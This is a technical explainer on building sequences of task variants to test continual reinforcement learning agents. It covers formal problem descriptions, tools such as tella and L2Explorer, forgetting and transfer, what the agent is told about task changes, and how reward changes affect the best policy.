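# Designing sequences of task variants to test continual reinforcement learning agents

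## What a curriculum of task variants is

A curriculum is a planned sequence of related problems, called task variants, used to test continual reinforcement learning programs. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Most research trains and tests the program on one fixed problem, while continual (or lifelong) reinforcement learning studies programs that must keep learning as the problem changes. To test such a program, researchers let it learn during some stretches of the curriculum and score it during others.

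The learning program is called the agent, and it interacts with an environment. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment produces a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. An episode is a run of steps from a starting situation to an end point, after which the environment resets. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) writes the policy as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Learning means changing the policy so that the expected return rises.

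Suppose an agent moves about a walled field collecting coloured objects, earning +1 for each red one and −1 for each blue one. An untrained agent wanders and its return stays near zero, while a trained one heads for red objects and steers around blue ones. If the two rewards are then swapped, the learned policy loses points and the agent has to learn again. Researchers can use a curriculum of such variants to measure how quickly the agent does so, and whether it can still collect red objects once the original rewards return.

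### The decision process and its parts

To say exactly what has changed between two versions of a problem, a designer needs a formal description of the problem. The usual one is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the action, with no further help from the past. "Partially observable" means that the agent never sees the state itself, only an observation that the state gives rise to. Johnson, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *L2Explorer*, a paper on a configurable 3D test world of that name, write the process as a tuple of seven parts:

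M = (S, A, O, R, T, φ, p)

| Part | What it is | In the collecting example | A possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | the set of states | where the agent and the objects are | the field grows |
| A | the set of actions | move, turn, pick up | the agent loses the pick-up action |
| O | the set of possible observations | colour images | depth images replace colour images |
| R | the reward function, which gives a number for a state, an action and the state that follows | +1 for red, −1 for blue | blue now earns points |
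| T | the dynamics T(s′\|s,a), the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s | how far one move carries the agent | the floor becomes slippery |
| φ | the observation model, which turns a state into an observation | the view from where the agent stands | the light dims |
| p | the distribution of starting states | a random spot on the field | always the same corner |

Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* that the agent sees only observations, so it has to form a belief about the true state from the history of its interactions. For example, a dim image may show a red object or a blue one, and the agent can sometimes tell which from what it saw three steps earlier.

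All seven parts stay fixed in ordinary reinforcement learning, but they may change over time in continual reinforcement learning. Johnson and colleagues let S, A, O, R, T and φ vary with the number of episodes, and a designer could vary the starting states too. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attaches a time index to every part of its tuple, so the problem could in principle differ at each step. According to the survey, benchmarks often divide the agent's experience into segments, hold the problem constant within each, and change only some of the parts between them. They commonly change the reward and dynamics, less commonly the observations, and leave the states and actions as they were. Changing fewer parts at once makes it much easier to explain a drop in the agent's score.

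A sequence of task variants can also be described as a single world with constant laws, which seems to change only because the agent cannot see everything that matters. On this view, the current variant is a hidden component of the state. Khetarpal and colleagues present this account alongside the time-varying one and regard the two as complementary. The choice between them rarely changes the test a designer builds, but it does change how a failure should be interpreted. If the variant is part of a hidden state, an agent that keeps chasing red objects after the swap has failed to infer that the variant changed, and may not have lost any skill.

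### A parameter vector that selects the variant

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) represents a family of related problems as a contextual decision process, (C, S, A, M(c)). C is a set of contexts, S and A are the states and actions that all the problems share, and M maps each context c to a decision process with its own dynamics, rewards and starting states. The context stays the same throughout an episode. Before the next episode, the environment may pick another at random, adversarially "or any other fashion", which includes following a test designer's fixed schedule.

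Hallak and colleagues' motivating case was a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, location or device. Adding these facts to the state would split the process into unconnected pieces, because no action turns one kind of visitor into another. A separate model for each context is more compact. Hallak and colleagues also distinguish visible contexts from hidden ones. If the contexts are visible and few, the learner can build one model for each. If they are hidden, it must use part of every episode to work out which context applies, so it unavoidably loses some reward.

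In practice, a curriculum designer treats the context as a vector of parameters. In the collecting example, it might list the reward for red, the reward for blue, the brightness of the light and the agent's speed. If the original problem is (1, −1, 1.0, 1.0), then (−1, 1, 1.0, 1.0) swaps the rewards and (1, −1, 0.2, 1.0) only dims the light. A curriculum is then essentially a list of these vectors, each paired with the amount of experience the agent gets on that variant. Narvekar and colleagues call such a vector a task descriptor, and give the size of a chessboard and the number of pawns as example entries.

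The original definition has to be adapted to cover every variant in the table above. It has no observation model, so a change of lighting requires M(c) to return a full POMDP. All contexts share one set of actions, so a variant that takes an action away has to keep that action in the set and make it useless. Baker, New and colleagues (2023) describe a later form in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, in which the context includes the random seeds that generate each episode as well as the parameters the designer chose. A tester can then train an agent on one set of contexts, test it on another, and use the difference in reward to measure generalisation.

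### Tasks, variants, blocks and lifetimes

Baker and colleagues define a task as a non-trivial capability that the agent must learn and on which a tester measures performance directly. In their example, tennis and badminton are two tasks, while tennis on grass by day and tennis on clay by night are variants of one task. A version of a task counts as a variant only if it poses a real learning challenge and lies outside the task's ordinary random variation. In the collecting example, swapping the objects' rewards makes a variant, but scattering the objects afresh each episode is random variation. Finding the way out of a maze would be a separate task. The boundary between a variant and a separate task is partly a matter of judgement.

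*Continual Reinforcement Learning with TELLA* (Fendley, Costello and colleagues, 2022) presents tella, a software package that structures curricula in four levels. A curriculum is a sequence of blocks, a block is a sequence of task blocks, and a task block is a sequence of task variants. A task variant is a single environment with its parameters and a limit on the agent's exposure, counted in steps or episodes. Without this limit, an agent with more practice would look better than an agent with a better learning method.

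Each block is either a learning block, in which the agent receives rewards and may improve, or an evaluation block, in which tella hides the rewards. Baker and colleagues' definition of evaluation also requires the agent to be "frozen", with no updates to its weights, the adjustable numbers in its neural network. Tella makes no assumptions about the agent's inner workings, so the agent's own code must do the freezing, and a careful tester checks that it does.

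A short curriculum for the collecting agent, again with illustrative numbers, could run as follows:

- an evaluation block with 50 episodes of "red pays" and 50 of "blue pays"
- a learning block with 1,000 episodes of "red pays"
- the same evaluation block again
- a learning block with 1,000 episodes of "blue pays"
- the evaluation block a last time

A lifetime is one agent's passage through all five blocks, with 2,000 episodes of learning and 300 of evaluation. An experiment in tella consists of an agent, a curriculum and a number of lifetimes. The software draws new random seeds for each lifetime and records them so that others can repeat the run. A designer may also give the agent all its experience of a variant in one long block or spread it over several short ones.

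The package requires all environments in a curriculum to share the same observation and action spaces, much as the contextual process does. It also notifies the agent when a block, a task or a variant begins and ends. The notice of a new task includes basic information about the task, according to APL's *tella* package page. This matters when reading results from the package, because an agent can learn of a switch from the software unless its code ignores these notices.

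Baker and colleagues use "block" to mean experience of a single task or variant, whereas a block in tella can hold several.

### Forgetting, transfer and plasticity

Forgetting is a loss of performance on an earlier variant after the agent has learned later ones. In neural networks the loss can be abrupt, and researchers then call it catastrophic forgetting. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) explain that this happens because training on the new task changes the weights that mattered for the old one. Our collector has forgotten if it can no longer gather red objects after a long period of gathering blue ones.

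Transfer is the effect of learning in one task variant on performance in another. Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on performance in a variant the agent has not yet trained on. An agent that has learned to walk up to red objects already knows how to approach objects, and may only need to learn that blue ones are now rewarded. Backward transfer is the effect of new learning on performance in an earlier variant. Either kind can be negative. For example, a strong habit of avoiding blue objects hinders an agent in a variant that rewards approaching them.

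Plasticity is the ability to keep learning new variants as well as a fresh agent would. Pan and colleagues treat transfer as a component of it, but an agent can show transfer without plasticity if it gets a head start on a new variant and still finishes below an agent that started from scratch. The survey reports that loss of plasticity has become a serious concern in its own right, after years of research focused on forgetting.

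A remedy for one of these problems can worsen another. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation, which keeps the weights that mattered for earlier tasks close to their old values. In *Progress & Compress*, Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018) later trained agents on several Atari games in turn and measured their scores on the next game. Agents with this protection reached only about half the score of an agent trained on that game alone. Unprotected agents reached between 98 and 125 percent of it, though nothing kept them from forgetting the earlier games. Testing only the newest game would favor the unprotected agents, so a curriculum also has to retest the earlier ones.

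How much an agent should remember is also an open question. Khetarpal and colleagues give the example of a person who played tennis when young and has not practised since. Nobody expects that person to play as well as before, so it may be fairer to expect an agent to recover a skill quickly than to retain it perfectly.

### Two uses of the word "curriculum"

In much of the literature, a curriculum is a way to teach an agent. Narvekar and colleagues define curriculum learning as a method of optimising the order of an agent's experience to improve its performance or training speed on a set of final tasks. Their example is Quick Chess, a children's game that starts with only pawns on a five-by-five board, then adds the king, and works up to the full game. They formally define a curriculum as a graph whose arrows show the order of training, with every path ending at the target task.

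A testing curriculum has no target task. Its designer fixes the sequence beforehand to find out how an agent copes with change, and performance in every variant counts. Narvekar and colleagues draw this contrast, noting that the teacher in curriculum learning controls the order of the tasks, and perhaps creates them, but does not care about performance on the intermediate ones. If an agent masters chess but can no longer play the pawn game, the teacher has succeeded, whereas a test of continual learning would count the lost skill as forgetting.

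The teacher may also adapt the order to the student's progress. In tella, by contrast, the curriculum specifies all access to data in advance, and the agent cannot change later blocks. The order can still differ between lifetimes, and Baker and colleagues used different permutations from run to run.

Confusing a curriculum meant to teach an agent with one meant to test it can spoil the test. If a designer orders the variants from easy to hard, the order itself helps the agent learn, so the agent's score partly reflects an advantage it would not have where tasks arrive in a less helpful order.

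### Where the practice came from

Early tests of this kind used Atari games, which were plentiful and already familiar to the field. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting*, Kirkpatrick and colleagues picked ten games at random for each experiment and trained the agent on them in random order, returning to games repeatedly. At intervals they tested the agent on all ten without letting it train. These phases were equivalent to learning and evaluation blocks. Each game was scored from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, for a maximum total of 10. With plain training the total stayed below 1, and the agent never learned to play more than one game. With elastic weight consolidation it learned several. Schwarz and colleagues used six games in a fixed order, with five visits to each and 50 million frames of play per visit, or 1.5 billion frames in all.

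Whole games are awkward for testing because two of them differ in nearly everything at once. A few months before the ten-game experiment, Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) tried something closer to today's task variants in *Progressive Neural Networks*. Alongside sequences of different games, they built "Pong Soup", a set of versions of Pong with added noise, a changed background, a zoomed view or a flipped picture. Because they knew what they had changed, they could trace what the network carried over. When they flipped the picture from left to right, the network reused its layers for low-level and mid-level vision but had to relearn most of the layer above them, because the paddle and the ball appeared in new places.

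Larger-scale work on such tests came with Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M), a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA first announced the programme in 2017 and had selected the research teams by May 2018, according to its *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018). Within a year the programme was supporting 30 groups, according to DARPA's *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019). The teams whose systems Baker and colleagues evaluated worked in five quite different environments, including a driving simulator and the strategy game StarCraft, so the evaluators needed a vocabulary of blocks, variants and lifetimes that would fit them all.

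The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built two tools for this work. L2Explorer is a world with adjustable settings, built because, as Johnson and colleagues argue, many games cannot be reconfigured enough and many randomly generated worlds offer too little control. The second tool, tella, addresses a problem that Fendley and colleagues observe, which is that two laboratories can use the same benchmark and still run different experiments if they order the tasks differently or allow different amounts of practice. DARPA's *L2M* page lists the programme as complete.

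## Deciding what the curriculum will test and what the agent is told

Before building any variants, a designer has to decide what the curriculum will test. For L2Explorer, Johnson and colleagues propose that each curriculum should have a testing hypothesis about a changing part of the POMDP. To state one, the designer names the part, such as the reward function or the observation model, and predicts how the change will affect the agent.

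The question "Is the agent robust to change?" is too vague to test because almost any result could count as an answer. To make it testable, the designer has to specify which part changes and by how much, what stays the same, what the agent learns beforehand, and what notice it gets. Before seeing any results, the designer also has to choose a score that would prove the prediction wrong. For example, the designer could predict that after 1,000 episodes of collecting blue objects in full light, the agent will keep at least 90 percent of its return when the light dims to a fifth, with the same rewards and map and no warning. If the return consistently falls to 70 percent across lifetimes, the prediction is false, and the dimmer light must be the cause because nothing else changed.

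The hypothesis also determines which learning blocks and evaluations the curriculum needs, and in what order. The dimming hypothesis needs one learning block and an evaluation at each light level. A hypothesis about forgetting, such as "learning that green objects give reward does not lower the return on a field of blue ones", needs an evaluation on the blue field both before and after the agent trains on the green objects.

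### The running example

The collecting agent gets a fixed set of variants, modelled on a sample curriculum that Johnson and colleagues sketch. From here on, blue objects give a positive reward and red ones a negative reward, the reverse of the opening example. The exact rewards and light levels are illustrative.

| Variant | Objects and rewards | Light |
|---|---|---|
| A | blue +1 | 1.0 |
| B | blue +1, red −1 | 1.0 |
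| C | blue +1, green +1 | 1.0 |
| D | blue +1, red −1, green +1 | 0.2 |
| B-reversed | blue −1, red +1 | 1.0 |

Variants A to D follow the sketch, in which D mixes B and C under different environmental conditions. The curriculum adds B-reversed because one simple rule, "collect blue and green, leave red", solves all the other variants.

### Changing one part or several

B and C each add one kind of object and its reward to A. D mixes the objects and dims the light, so if the agent's return drops on D, the designer cannot tell which change is responsible.

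The remedy is to test the two changes separately as well. Suppose that a trained agent earns 85 percent of the available reward on D's objects in full light, 80 percent on B in dim light, and only 40 percent on D itself (again, illustrative numbers). Neither change alone does much harm. A plausible explanation is that red and green look alike in dim light. The confusion does not affect the agent in B, which has no green objects, or in C, which has no red ones. A curriculum that changed only one thing at a time would miss this failure, so there is a case for combined changes too, especially since a robot that moves to a new building will meet new light, floors and objects all at once.

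The number of variants needed to cover every combination of settings grows quickly, and four parameters with two settings each already require 16. A sensible compromise is to change each parameter alone first, then add only the combinations named in the hypothesis.

*Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Anand and Precup, 2023) includes one test that changes only the rewards and another that changes the rewards, dynamics and observations together. The first uses JellyBeanWorld, an endless grid of coloured items. Every 150,000 steps the rewards for red and blue items swap between −1 and +2, while green items always give 0.1. The second picks one of three small arcade games at random every 500,000 steps. In JellyBeanWorld, a standard deep Q-network (DQN), which learns a value for each action in each situation, got worse over time. Because only the rewards had switched,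 Anand and Precup could trace this to the conflicting values it had to learn. Their own method had a large lead in JellyBeanWorld and a smaller one on the games, but the games differ in too many ways to show why the lead shrank.

### Virtual and real drift

Knowing which part of the POMDP changed is not enough to tell whether the agent's old behaviour is still right. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by distinguishing two kinds of drift. In a virtual drift, the agent meets new observations, but the right response to every earlier observation stays the same. In a real drift, the right response changes for an observation the agent has already met.

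Their example is a robot that earns rewards or punishments for touching objects. At first, it faces an object that earns a reward of 10 when touched. If a second object appears that it should not touch, the drift is virtual, because touching the original object is still right. If touching the original object now brings a punishment, the drift is real. In the running example, the move from A to B is virtual and the move from B to B-reversed is real.

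Virtual drift can come from rare observations becoming common, which Cossu and colleagues call "zoom-in" drift, or from wholly new observations, which they call "expansionary" drift. If A had contained one red object in every thousand, the change to B would be a zoom-in drift, because the agent would have had little practice with red objects. Real drifts also vary in how many observations they affect. If red objects started to give reward while blue ones kept their value, the agent would need to respond differently only to views containing red objects. Both virtual and real drift can be sudden or gradual.

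The hypothesis should state both which part of the POMDP changes and whether old responses remain right, because the part that changes does not determine the kind of drift. Doubling every reward changes the reward function but not the best actions. A camera fault that swaps red and blue changes only the observation model, but the agent must now respond to the same picture with the opposite action.

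The distinction also affects how to judge forgetting. Cossu and colleagues observe that continual learning research has mostly studied virtual drifts, where old knowledge stays valid and a good learner keeps all of it. Two common remedies for forgetting, replay (which mixes stored experience into new training) and regularisation (which includes elastic weight consolidation), assume this. After a real drift, both pull the network towards behaviour that no longer works, and the conflicting signals can prevent it from settling on any policy. If B-reversed permanently replaces B, the agent should drop its old habit, so a curriculum should count the loss as a fault only if B will return.

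### Variants that look alike and need opposite actions

B and B-reversed look identical until the agent picks something up. In B, a blue object gives a reward of +1 and a red one gives −1, and B-reversed swaps these rewards. Suppose a blue and a red object lie side by side, and a frozen agent that decides from the current image alone takes the blue one with probability p and the red one with probability q. Its expected reward is p − q in B and q − p in B-reversed. These sum to zero, so the agent can't do well on both, however long it trained before being frozen.

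In *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe an agent that leaves an office to find a printer and may end up in either of two places that both look like "hall" but require different actions. An agent that treats them as one place cannot act optimally. When the agent sees the full state, there is always an optimal policy that uses only the current state, but *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) points out that under partial observation a policy with memory may do much better than one without.

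In the collecting example, an agent that remembers rewards can do almost as well as one that knows the variant from the start. Suppose an episode has 20 pairs of objects, one red and one blue, and the agent takes one object from each pair. An agent with memory can take a blue object first and switch to red if it loses a point. It earns 20 in B and 18 in B-reversed, an average of 19. An agent that knows the variant from the start earns 20 in both.

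Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Same State, Different Task*, call this kind of conflict "interference" and distinguish it from forgetting. In one experiment, they rewarded an agent for holding a pendulum at +90 degrees in one task and at −90 degrees in the other, and alternated the tasks every 20,000 steps. An agent with a single policy and a shared store of past experience learned to hold the pendulum at 0 degrees, a compromise that fails both tasks. The old experience was still available for replay, so lost data cannot explain the failure.

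Kessler and colleagues' own agent, OWL, shares most of its network between tasks but has a separate output layer, or head, for each one. During testing, it is not told which task it faces. It tries the heads, compares each head's predictions with the rewards it receives, and increasingly uses the head with the smallest error. They also tested a version that was given the task label, to measure how much performance OWL lost without it.

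On five small mazes with similar views, the version with the label scored 0.85 and the version without it scored 0.59. An upper-bound method, which had a separate store of experience and a separate head for each task, scored 0.99. A good part of the gap between the unlabelled version and the upper bound therefore came from choosing the wrong head, and most of the rest came from forgetting or incomplete learning. On a second set of five mazes the two versions scored 0.60 and 0.63, which suggests that the label did not help there. Results varied widely between runs, so small differences mean little.

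A fall in score can therefore reflect a missing cue or a lost skill. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) also draws this distinction. To separate the two causes, a designer can repeat the evaluation with the label supplied. If the score recovers, the agent lacked a cue. This works only for an agent that can use a label, for example through separate heads. For other agents, training on all the variants together, a baseline covered later, shows whether the agent could have learned them all.

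Evaluation can also remove the cue. Tella hides rewards during evaluation blocks, and B and B-reversed differ only in their rewards. Unless the software's notices identify the variant, an agent can't tell which one it is in and will average zero across the two, whatever it remembers. To avoid this, the designer can freeze the weights but still let the agent observe its rewards, as OWL's head selection requires. The designer can also add a visual cue. L2Explorer has a setting for the colour of the boundary wall, which could be white in B and black in B-reversed. The agent's images then differ whenever the wall is in view, so a single policy without memory can serve both variants.

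### Giving the task identity

Meinert and colleagues distinguish two kinds of help a designer can give. A task identity helps the agent choose how to act, while a notice of a task boundary helps determine when the learning process stores or reorganises what the agent has learned. The designer can give the identity, only the notice, or neither.

*Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Caccia, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) treats the task as a hidden part of the state, as described earlier. An agent given the task label can use a policy π(a | sʰ, s°), where sʰ is the task and s° is the visible rest of the state, and the problem becomes fully observable. Without the label, the policy has to depend on the agent's history.

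Telling the agent which task it faces suits a test of retention, because the agent does not have to work this out for itself and a low score is more likely to reflect lost skill. Task labels also make some protective methods possible, such as freezing a separate set of weights for each task. However, deployed agents rarely have such labels, and using one output head per task makes the network grow with the number of tasks.

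Agents given task labels do not always outperform agents without them, so their scores are not a safe upper limit, although researchers have often treated them as one. Caccia and colleagues built 3RL, which combines replay with a recurrent network, a network that carries a memory from step to step. They tested it on a sequence of ten robot-arm tasks with a million steps each, and on a harder sequence of 20 tasks with 500,000 steps each. Without labels, 3RL beat every other continual learner on both sequences, including those that had labels. Anand and Precup found something similar in JellyBeanWorld, where their method, which was not told the current reward rule, outperformed a DQN that was told the rule and had a separate head for each one. They suggest that the shared layers kept changing while a head was unused, so the head no longer fitted them when its rule came back. They add that much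 larger or pre-trained networks might behave differently.

Caccia and colleagues' explanation is that an agent with a label may memorise a solution for each task, while an agent with a memory learns to adapt. In an earlier version of the paper, they give the example of a robot that first learns to open a door and then to close one. Both tasks start with grasping the handle, so a recurrent network could reuse the grasp and work out from context whether to pull or push. In that version, however, the continual learners mastered only four of the ten tasks in the shorter sequence, and adding a recurrent network to a labelled agent did not help. The benefit of memory may also be smaller where tasks have less in common than these did.

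### Signalling only that the task changed

Anand and Precup (2023) call learning "semi-continual" when the agent is told that the task has changed but not which task it now faces. Their method estimates value as the sum of a permanent estimate, which learns slowly, and a transient one, which learns fast. When the task changes, the agent consolidates what it has just learned into the permanent estimate and resets the transient one. Signalling the change lets a designer study adaptation without also testing whether the agent can detect a change, and it allows a fair test of methods that need to know when to consolidate.

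Signalling only that the variant has changed may also reveal which variant is current. If a curriculum only alternates between B and B-reversed, an agent that remembers the previous variant can work out the current one from the signal alone. With three or more variants in a varying order, the agent learns that the variant has changed but still has to find out which one it now faces.

### Withholding both

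Telling the agent nothing about the tasks is the most convincing choice for a claim about deployment. It is also the least common in research. Pan and colleagues report that most methods assume tasks given in advance, with clear boundaries between them. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the limited progress without such help to the difficulty of recognising when a task has changed. A low score in this setting is the hardest to interpret because the agent may have detected the change slowly, misidentified the task or lost the skill.

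Agents can still be tested without being told when the task changes. In their 2023 paper, Anand and Precup also ran their method without these signals, consolidating at fixed intervals and shrinking the transient estimate instead of resetting it. In a small grid world, most settings still beat ordinary Q-learning, even when the interval was far from the true time between changes. In *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they trained agents, including one using a newer version of the method, for 250,000 steps on a task with photographs as observations, then changed the task without telling their own agent. Over the next 50,000 steps, it adapted faster than three rival methods that were told about the change, including one that reset its whole network.

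Comparisons like these mix the effect of disclosure with the effect of the method, because the agents with and without help also differ in design. It is cleaner to run the same agent under each condition, as Kessler and colleagues did with and without the label. The agent needs no label for variants A to D, because one policy solves them all if the agent can tell the colours apart. For B and B-reversed, the designer should run all three conditions and report the performance gaps between them.

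Under any of these conditions, the agent may receive more information than the experiment's label suggests. 3RL acts without a task identity, but Meinert and colleagues point out that its replay scheme stores data from the current task separately from older tasks, so its training still uses information about when the task changes. Episode resets can also act as a signal. Tuning can leak information too, because a researcher who picks the learning rate by running whole lifetimes has used information about the future that an agent with a single life would not have. So can a fixed schedule. If B gives way to B-reversed every 1,000 episodes, an agent that can count episodes can predict the switch without detecting any change in the rewards.

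## Building variants that change rewards or observations

The designer has to change only the chosen part of the POMDP. This is fairly easy for rewards and observations in software that builds each world from a list of settings, as L2Explorer does.

### How L2Explorer builds a variant

L2Explorer runs on Unity, a commercial engine for 3D games. At each reset, Python code sends the engine a JSON file, a plain-text list of named settings and their values, and the engine builds the world from it. In the part of such a file that Johnson and colleagues print, some settings describe the environment, such as the wall colour, the light intensity and the size of the map. Others describe the agent, including its top speed and the size of the image it receives. The rest give each object's 3D model, class, position, colour and reward, along with rules for when it gives the reward and when it disappears.

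Every task has a base file, and the code makes a variant by overwriting some of its entries. Some settings stay fixed because they define the task, some define the variant, and the code samples others at random within a variant. In the collecting example, the map size and the pick-up rule could be fixed, the light and the objects' colours and rewards could define the variant, and the objects' positions could be random. To turn variant A into variant B, the designer adds some pure red objects, with the colour (1, 0, 0) and a reward of −1.

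Copying a setting can introduce an unintended change. The object in the printed file gives a reward of 100 when the agent bumps into it or uses the "interact" action, but it disappears only after the "interact" action. A designer who reuses that entry should check whether an agent can earn the reward repeatedly by bumping into the object.

Johnson and colleagues describe five tasks:

| Task | What the agent must do | Reward settings | Observation settings |
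|---|---|---|---|
| Find Objects | interact with objects that give reward | the value of each object | the model of the target object |
| Get to Goal | reach a target position | partial ("soft") rewards, added objects with negative rewards | visual landmarks |
| Select Object | pick the correct object and leave the others | the probability that each object pays out | object models |
| Moving Object | find objects that move | the value of each object | colours and models, as in Find Objects |
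| Scavenger Hunt | interact with objects in the right order | how the rewards are distributed | visual landmarks, object models |

Colour and lighting are set in the same file, so a designer can change them in any of the five. The agent's sensor can also vary, returning a colour image, a depth image (which records distances in shades of grey) or a segmentation map (which marks each object by its class).

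The 2022 paper describes curricula for L2Explorer but does not compare continual learners. Its only learning result is a curve for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on a simple object-finding task. Baker and colleagues later reported scores for one lifelong deep Q-learning agent in this environment. The agent's score for maintaining performance on earlier tasks averaged −4 with a standard deviation of 11, so a typical lifetime could show either a loss or a gain.

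### Which reward changes alter the best policy

A new reward function requires new behaviour only if it changes which policy has the highest expected return. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes the ranking of policies. If two policies have expected returns of 10 and 6, multiplying the rewards by five raises their returns to 50 and 30. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) calls this transformation positive linear scaling.

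Adding the same amount to every reward is less safe. If every episode has the same length, the best policy doesn't change, because all policies gain equally. But suppose an episode ends when the agent picks up the last blue object. If the designer adds 0.1 to the reward for every step, the agent does best to leave that object on the ground until just before time runs out.

Soft rewards can cause similar trouble. If an agent earns points for moving towards a goal and loses none for moving away, it can collect points by walking back and forth forever. The standard safeguard is potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), such as minus the distance to the goal, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step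 of delay. Over an episode, the discounted added terms cancel in pairs. If the potential is zero at the end, they leave only −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

Changing the size of only some rewards does not always change the best policy. Suppose the collecting agent has time to visit only one of two patches, one with 10 blue objects and the other with 6 green ones. If every object is worth +1, the blue patch is better, by 10 to 6. Raising green to +1.5 leaves blue ahead by 10 to 9, but raising it to +2 puts green ahead by 12 to 10. The best policy switches when green passes about +1.67, so a designer who wants the new rewards to change the best policy has to calculate that threshold.

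Even when the best policy does change, the agent may lose little by ignoring the change. One world in *DARLING* (2026) has an easy target near the start of a chain of rooms and a hard one in the last room. Between the first phase and the second, the easy target's reward rises from 0.1 to 1 and the hard target's falls from 1 to 0.6, so the easy target becomes the better one by a wide margin. In another world, two long branches end in rewards of 1 and 0.95, which swap places between phases. An agent that keeps to its old branch after the swap still earns about 95 percent of the larger reward, so its score is weak evidence of whether it adapted.

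Reversing the sign of every reward turns the best policy into the worst. Reversing only some signs can move the agent's best target to another place, as in the grid world of coloured mushrooms in *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026). At first, purple mushrooms in the top region give +4 and orange ones −2, while in the bottom region purple gives −8 and orange −14. Every 250,000 steps, the rewards switch between this arrangement and one in which everything in the top region gives a negative reward, while in the bottom region orange gives +4 and purple −2. The mushrooms look the same throughout.

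Tang and colleagues froze their agents after 5 million steps to confirm that the agents depended on continued learning. Scores fell, and agents without memory could collect mushrooms well only on the side where they were collecting them when frozen. A designer can use the same check on a new reward variant. If a frozen agent's score does not fall when the rewards change, the variant does not require new learning.

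Changing the size of a penalty may not change the best policy, for example when the reward for touching red objects drops from −1 to −3 but the agent can always walk around them.

L2Explorer's Select Object task can also change how often an object gives a reward. The best policy depends on each object's expected reward, which is the probability of a reward times its size. An object that gives +2 half the time has the same expected reward as one that always gives +1. If two objects give rewards of the same size and the second does so with probability 0.5, lowering the first object's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 doesn't change the best choice, but lowering it to 0.4 makes the second object better.

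Random payouts also take longer to learn. Suppose two objects pay 1 with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. After n tries of each, the standard error of the measured gap is √((0.24 + 0.25)/n), so the agent needs about 200 tries of each object before the expected gap of 0.1 is twice the standard error. If a learning block allows only 50 tries, the results would depend mostly on luck.

Moving the target also changes the reward function. *Demonstration-Guided Continual Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2025) includes a two-dimensional navigation test with three types of sequence. The first moves only the goal, the second moves only the puddles that the agent has to avoid, and the third moves both. The first type isolates the reward change. In L2Explorer's Get to Goal, by contrast, the code can sample the goal's position at random within a variant. Whether a new target needs a new policy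 depends on what the agent can see. If a visible marker shows the goal, the policy "go to the marker" works wherever the goal is.

### When a harmless rescaling upsets learning

Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant doesn't change the best policy, but it can disrupt learning. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) includes a test on two MinAtar games, which are small versions of Atari games, with all rewards multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 or 100. The standard algorithm A2C kept at least 80 percent of its normal performance at four of the five scales in Breakout, but at only two in Freeway.

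Gradually rescaling rewards can also raise or lower an agent's score. In *Reward Inflation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) raised or lowered all rewards by a fixed percentage every 100,000 steps while agents learned eight simulated robot tasks, then scored the agents on the original rewards. Over 3 million steps, a 2 percent rise multiplies the rewards by about 1.8, a 2 percent cut by about 0.55, and a 10 percent rise by about 17. On a combined scale from 0 to 100, agents scored 68.6 with constant rewards, 81.3 with the 2 percent rise, 36.8 with the 2 percent cut, and 46.6 with the 10 percent rise.

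The combined scale exaggerates the differences because it sets the worst method on each task to 0 and the best to 100. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, for example, the 2 percent cut lowered the actual return by only 8 percent. The best rate also differed between tasks, and the 10 percent rise worked best on one of them.

Lee and colleagues trace the effect to two causes. First, the agent learns from a buffer of replayed experience, and each stored reward keeps the scale it had when the agent received it. Recent experience therefore gets more weight than old experience when rewards rise, and less when they fall. Second, once the agent's value estimates have caught up, the gradient that trains them grows roughly with the square of the reward scale, so a tenfold rise in rewards makes it about a hundred times larger. A sudden rescaling between blocks would produce the same mixture of scales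 in the buffer, with old experience of a blue object worth +1 beside new experience of the same object worth +10.

Adding a constant can be worse, even where it leaves the best policy unchanged. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) added 100 to every reward in tasks that have no episodes. On HalfCheetah, four standard algorithms lost between 55 and 96 percent of their advantage over random play, after the added 100 was subtracted from their scores. With a discount factor of 0.99, the extra 100 per step adds 10,000 to the value of every state, and the network has to pick out the small differences between states on top of that offset.

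Some agents cannot detect a change in the size of a reward. Wan and colleagues note that existing methods for Atari games replace each reward with its sign (−1, 0 or 1). If a designer raises the reward for green objects from +1 to +2, such an agent receives the same signal as before. Its failure to switch to the green patch would be due to its preprocessing, not an inability to adapt.

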